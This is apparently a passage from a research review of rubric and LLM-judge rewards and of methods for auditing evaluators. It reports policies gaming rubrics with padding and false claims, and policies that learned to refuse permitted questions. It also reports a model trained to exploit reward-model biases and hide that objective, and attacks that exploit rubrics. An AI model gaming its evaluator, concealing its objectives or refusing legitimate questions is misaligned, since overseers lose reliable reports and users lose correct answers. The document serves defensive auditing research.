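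Combining judges can also help, but simple averaging may not. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a policy that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with about 0.34 when using DeepSeek's ratings alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best version also gave more weight to the more confident judge and scored 0.364.

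That last result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the best version used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as training judges, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. Filtering out disagreements also can't remove an error that both judges make, such as the shared bias that remained in Yue and Vance's panel of five.

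### Meeting more criteria with a worse answer

The other failure in the warfarin example, false claims that no criterion covers, can occur even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

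The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Training with the weak judge lowered quality more, and in medicine overall quality fell more than twice as much.

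The judges' instructions may have contributed to this result. Under their prompt, a response that lists many items and gets several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it determines how the judges should weigh completeness against accuracy. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

### Too few penalties?

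Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics reward adding content and rarely penalise bad content. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence criteria, which test whether a response contains something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which test whether it avoids errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric can list the few facts that belong in an answer, but not every false or irrelevant statement that could appear in one.

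During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any answer. When the policy met more presence criteria on a question, its answer also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of criteria met, so the additional errors seem to come mainly from the longer answers containing more claims.

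This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not change the balance of the rubrics and train again, so something else about the training could have made the answers longer.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of that kind in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same base model and medical questions but a different training judge. GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the untrained model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt.

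| Training reward | Rubric score | Win rate against untrained model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

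Giving the existing absence criteria more weight barely helped, so the 90-to-9 split can't be the whole explanation. Those criteria probably cover only particular faults, so the policy can still add other false or useless material. The two general criteria cover everything, but rubrics in this collection average about 26 criteria, so two more may have had little influence.

The most successful reward checks every sentence. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric, and the reward combines it with the ordinary rubric score $S$:

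$$R = \frac{2PS}{P+S}.$$

Suppose an answer scores 0.40 on the rubric and 6 of its 10 sentences are correct and necessary. Its reward is 0.48. If the policy adds ten sentences, only one of them useful, and the rubric score rises to 0.45, precision falls from 6/10 to 7/20 and the reward drops to 0.39, whereas the standard reward would have increased.

These results support the idea that missing penalties cause much of the damage. The high win rate does not depend entirely on the judge's instructions, since the same policy won 84.8% of comparisons with a different prompt. But rewarding the judge's overall preference worked almost as well by that measure. The clearest advantage of checking sentences is that the policy kept more of its gain on the rubric.

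### Or is adding up the points the mistake?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the one vital point by earning several easy ones. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right.

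| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if every criterion holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

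After training on the weighted sum, the policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

Changing how the criteria combined, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it. These results are averages of three training runs, which makes them more reliable than results from a single run. They are compatible with Ryu and colleagues' explanation, because most of the loss remained. The study's own method groups the criteria and adds a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, but it reached only 36.8. Its reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can increase the reward.

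The damage also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but rose by 16 points in writing. Judges without a rubric sometimes disagreed about whether the answers had become worse. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. At least one of these judges must have a strong bias, so a preference given without a rubric is not a neutral measure of quality.

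### Rubrics that reward a bluff

A rubric can also contain a bad criterion. Kimi K2's rubric was designed to discourage hedging, but a model can write such a criterion without being told to. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question called for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and no such probability.

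A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, as if having no trials meant there was no effect, and another 15 for using no uncertain language. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no basis for a number scored 36.

The researchers tested eleven rubric writers on 150 such questions. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. An attack succeeded if the answer made an unsupported claim and scored at least as high as an honest one. Success rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

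These rates do not predict how often training would go wrong, because a policy normally has to discover by trial and error what a rubric rewards. They also depend on which model decides that a claim is unsupported. On 45 harder questions, the success rate for one set of answers was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the checker. Rubrics based on a prepared description of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on those questions, so a rubric can reward honesty if its writer recognises the trap.

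### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to improve rubrics before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, if a rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, the response can add that Paris is in Asia and still get full marks. After a judge confirms the flaw, the rubric is revised to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

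The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an actual flawed response.

The researchers also trained three small models with the rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With length controlled, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on one benchmark rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best competing rubrics. This is only indirect evidence that the repairs prevent reward hacking, because the researchers did not track whether rubric scores and answer quality diverged during training. In the main experiments, the same language model served as the attacker, the judge that confirmed the flaws and the repairer, so any type of flaw it can't detect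 would stay in the rubric.

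## How can an evaluator's blind spots be audited?

A team can check an evaluator before, during, and after training a model on the evaluator's grades. Before training, the team plants known flaws in good responses and sees whether the scores fall. During training, it compares the evaluator's verdicts with those of a reference panel of stronger evaluators kept out of training. After training, it tests the new model on each kind of question separately. The evidence for each step comes from different studies, so it is less clear how well the steps work together.

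### Planting a flaw on each dimension

The team starts with responses that experts have checked. For each dimension, it makes copies with one flaw added, along with some harmless edits to measure false alarms. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps, and the verified response is "Cool it within an hour, keep it in the fridge and eat it within a day. Official advice varies, so I'm not certain that a second day is unsafe." The table gives invented examples of edited copies.

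| What the copy tests | Change to the response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Within a day" becomes "within a month" |
| Completeness | The advice to cool the rice within an hour is gone |
| Calibration | "I'm not certain" becomes "I'm certain" |
| Subtle harm | New last sentence: "If it smells fine, it's safe." |
| False alarms | The same advice in different words |

These edits are all short, which avoids the size mismatch that weakened the comparison in *Style Outweighs Substance*. But they differ in severity, since month-old rice could make someone very ill, while a misplaced "I'm certain" probably does little harm here. The team therefore compares penalties only between flaws that experts have graded as equally severe.

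Experts may need to grade only a sample. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of findings with a written rubric and used the lower grade when the models disagreed. A clinician with no role in the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. The clinician's grades matched in nine cases and differed by one grade in the other three.

Auditors should also plant omissions that remove a fact from one place in the response but leave it in another. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues corrected, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so an audit that only removed facts completely would leave out a common case.

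### How many pairs does the test need?

An evaluator that can't detect a flaw will have a paired discrimination of about 0.5, but so will a weak evaluator in a small test. Suppose the team uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true paired discrimination of $D$. If there are no ties, the number of pairs it needs is

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{D(1-D)}}{D - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

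The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For $D = 0.55$, this is $(0.98 + 0.418)^2 / 0.05^2$, or about 780 pairs. For $D = 0.60$ it is about 195 pairs, and for $D = 0.70$ it is 47. Halving the distance between $D$ and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

By this formula, Fox and colleagues' 293 omission pairs were enough to detect a paired discrimination of about 0.58. A judge with a true value of 0.55 would have looked better than chance in only about 40% of tests of this size.

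Ties reduce the number of pairs needed because they make the result less variable. If half of the pairs tie, about 390 pairs are enough to detect 0.55. Planting several flaws in the same response increases the number needed because their results are correlated. With four flaws per response and a correlation of 0.2, the team needs about 1,250 pairs instead of 780.

Comparing dimensions takes even more data. The team needs about 1,530 pairs of each type to show that an evaluator with a paired discrimination of 0.60 on factual errors does worse on omissions, at 0.55. A small audit can therefore find that an evaluator misses omissions, but it can't rank five dimensions with similar scores.

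### Counting rejected answers by kind

Planted flaws test whether the evaluator penalises bad responses. The team also needs to know whether it rejects good ones, and whether those rejections fall on particular kinds of question. Yue and Vance recommend scoring answers that the untrained model gives with high agreement, or a sample that someone has verified, and counting the rejections by kind of question.

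Their experiments suggest this count is a useful warning. On questions asking which country a place is in, the judges rejected 62% of the correct training answers that Llama was sure of, and the trained policies later refused most new questions of that kind. On questions about the capitals of former states, the policies lost at most 12% of the category when judges rejected at most two of the twelve correct training answers. They lost between 28% and 98% when judges rejected seven or more, and between 5% and 65% when judges rejected four to six, so the count can't predict the loss precisely.

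Small categories also produce false alarms. If a judge rejects 10% of good answers in every category, a category with twelve good answers has a 2.6% chance of four or more rejections. A team that checks 40 such categories should expect about one to reach four by chance. It can collect more answers in that category before changing the judge.

Answer keys need the same check. On one dataset, Yue and Vance's key accepted only text that matched its short reference answers, so it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. Four of the six Qwen policies trained with that key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

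### Searching for biases that nobody listed

A team can plant only the flaws it thinks of. *RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, has a language model suggest what else to test:

1. A small language model, the explainer, reads two responses to which a reward model gave different scores, and proposes reasons for the difference.
2. Another model edits the proposed behaviour into the lower-scoring response and out of the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
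3. The reward model scores the edited responses. A reason survives if the first score rises and the second falls.
4. The researchers train the explainer to prefer the reasons that survived over those that failed, so that it proposes better ones for new pairs.

In one case, a user asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason for one response's higher reward was that it answered directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-reward response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from the higher-reward response lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. Both results were consistent with the proposed reason.

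The test matters because many plausible reasons are wrong. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the explainers' reasons passed it, depending on the explainer and the reward model. For GPT-4o, which received no such training, 35% to 38% passed.

A surviving reason isn't necessarily a bias, since answering directly is often good. The researchers therefore filtered out reasons related to real quality. From 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they were left with six suspected biases:

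- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details back
- mentioning neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

The last of these is a problem for anyone trying to reward calibration. In the example, "with roughly 80–90% confidence" is added to "around 70% accuracy", which looks careful but has no basis in the question.

The search was less open-ended than it seems because the explainer's training data included examples of padding and polished wording, in the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues with exaggerated length and jargon.

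To repair reward models, the researchers added the suspected biases to rejected responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. They also trained a comparison version on the same amount of ordinary data. Both benchmarks in the table test resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
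| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The repair carried over to both benchmarks, but most of the gain on RewardHackBench came from ordinary data. Targeting the biases added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points on that benchmark, and 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points on JudgeBiasBench. The Skywork model, initially the strongest of the three, gained almost nothing. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the repaired models' scores rose or fell by less than two points.

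### Spaces, invented details and voters who dislike refusals

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched more widely for biases. A language model read responses on one of 20 topics, along with their rewards, and proposed features the reward model might reward. Other models then rewrote responses with and without each feature. The researchers counted a feature as a bias if it raised the reward but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for the response. They kept the most promising features, had a model write variations on them, and repeated the process.

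The search targeted an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Ten of the 17 final candidate preferences held up on new prompts. The search found the strangest one, a preference for three spaces between words, through a typo in a sampled response.

The search found a more worrying bias on questions about plausible but made-up events, where the reward model gave higher scores to responses that quoted a named official without a source. The researchers suspected a broader problem and tested whether adding specific false details about the event would raise the reward. It did, by 2.52 on average, although Claude preferred the version with those details only 15.6% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the version with false details a 93% chance of being preferred.

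This method can find only disagreements between the reward model and Claude, so it can't find a blind spot that they share. Some disagreements may not be faults of the reward model. For example, one "bias" on the final list was suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer if the topic was causing distress. The search is also limited to features that appear in at least some of the sampled responses. If every response omits the same warning, there is no difference in reward for the search to detect.

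Preference data can reveal a problem before anyone trains a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes data as a few active features at a time, to learn how the two responses in each pair typically differ. A language model then described each feature, and the paper fitted people's choices to each one, controlling for length. The table shows how much some features changed a response's chance of winning.

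| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |

These preferences could teach a reward model to underweight safety, honesty about uncertainty and completeness. Relabelling the LMArena examples that involved refusals raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. But the features capture only about two thirds of what a reward model could learn from the choices. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about factual accuracy.

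Sparse features can also describe the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds them into the model, so a developer can trace each score to a small number of features. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses them to find which superficial features most affect an existing reward model on a new dataset, then edits only the final layer. One version raised scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged across five reward models. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model as its own adversary to find failures without starting from a list of features.

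### What does a benchmark score add?

Public benchmarks make it easy to reject a weak evaluator, but they don't cover every dimension of response quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, the evaluator must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, tests whether an evaluator prefers every correct answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The table gives scores for three leading evaluators of 2025.

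| Subset | Skywork-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| **Average** | **84.1** | **79.5** | **76.5** |

Newer judges do better, as Hossain and colleagues' results show, although their test used pairs, where guessing scores 50%.

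No subset is devoted to omissions or honest hedging. The factuality labels required agreement between two language models, so an error that both missed would end up in the labels. The Skywork model in the table has the highest factuality score of the three, but it is also the one that rewarded invented details about made-up events.

The safety subset is a poor test of subtle harm because the correct response is the one that doesn't comply with the request. *UNMASK* (2026), an automated search for superficial cues, found that apologetic refusals were an almost perfect sign of the correct response in this subset. An evaluator could therefore score well by rewarding apologies.

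*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) advises against using the original RewardBench because top models had little room left to improve on it and GPT-4 had chosen some of the "correct" responses. It recommends RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used RewardBench 2, but left out the Ties subset because it didn't fit the test format.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good training signal either. Malik and colleagues found that a policy could do much worse if its reward model came from a different model family, regardless of the reward model's score.

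### Comparing the judge with a panel during training

Once training starts, the team regularly gives a sample of the policy's new responses to both the training judge and the reference panel. The change in the gap between them matters more than its size. Suppose the judge initially passes 70% of responses and the panel 60%. After 100 steps, the judge passes 90% and the panel 62%. The initial 10-point gap may exist because the judge is more lenient, but the gap has since grown to 28 points. The panel therefore doesn't recognise most of the apparent improvement. Comparing individual criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues did every 25 steps, can show which ones account for the widening gap.

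These checks have to start early. In Wang's experiments with small policies, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose 30% of the way from its starting level to 100% within about 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the policy and judge. In 33 of 42 runs, this happened before the accuracy of the policy's training samples peaked, so rising accuracy would have been falsely reassuring.

If a program can check the answers, it can replace the panel, but the team has to check the program too. Wang examined 300 answers from runs in which the policy's format had drifted. The judge had accepted all of these answers and the program had marked them all wrong. The program had misread 5.7% of them.

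### Breaking down the results after training

After training, the team compares the new model with the untrained one on each kind of question. It measures four things:

- how often the new model refuses questions that the old one answered correctly
- how many false claims it makes
- how many expected facts it leaves out
- how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy

An overall average can hide a large loss in a small category. On a set of questions like Yue and Vance's training set, refusing every question about former-state capitals would raise the overall refusal rate by only about two percentage points. Auditors can decide where to look first by counting the judge's rejections before training. Yue and Vance ranked the answers a policy knew before training by how likely its judge was to reject them. After training, the policy refused to give answers in the top fifth 26 percentage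 points more often than those in the bottom fifth, beyond any such difference after training with random rejections.

The team should count the false claims in each answer as well as calculate the percentage of claims that are false. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, that percentage hardly changed when the answers grew longer.

For refusals, the team can block phrases such as "I don't know", as Yue and Vance did, to check whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. Policies trained with strict judges had kept most of their knowledge. But when forced to answer, the four Qwen policies that refused everything after training with an answer key were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Relaxing the refusals would therefore help only the policies trained with strict judges.

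Questioning a model may not reveal that it exploits its evaluator. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to do whatever it believed reward models favour, and to hide this. Simple tests that used only the model's outputs failed to uncover the objective. An internal feature was active when the model exploited reward models' biases, but the researchers did not test whether finding that feature would have helped an auditor.

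Laboratories' disclosures about Kimi K2's rubric and Claude Opus 4.8's grader awareness are useful warnings. But neither reports a grader's error rate, so outsiders can't use them to judge how often a grader misses a false claim or an omission.

### What can a careful audit miss?

If a panel of language models shares the training judge's blind spots, the gap between them stays small while the policy gets worse. Experts should therefore check some verdicts on which the judge and panel agree. A physician reviewed ten notes on which Fox and colleagues' pipeline and their best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. That is good evidence for the pipeline, but reviewing disagreements can't reveal an omission that both missed. If experts check 300 randomly chosen agreements and find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among agreements is below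 about 1%.

Planted flaws may also differ from the ones models make. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, and two of them wrote notes describing a physical examination after a telephone consultation, when none could have taken place. A team that plants wrong doses and missing allergies might never think to test for invented examinations. The team can find new flaws to plant by reading a sample of real responses. It can also use that sample to reset the evaluator's thresholds, which did not carry over from planted flaws to real notes.

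An evaluator that passes before training can fail once the policy changes. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at the start, and between 47% and 99% later in training. Wang tested the most promising early predictor of this failure on three new judges, but the result was inconclusive. Until there is a measurement that reliably predicts this failure, the team has to repeat the planted-flaw test during training, using responses from the current policy.
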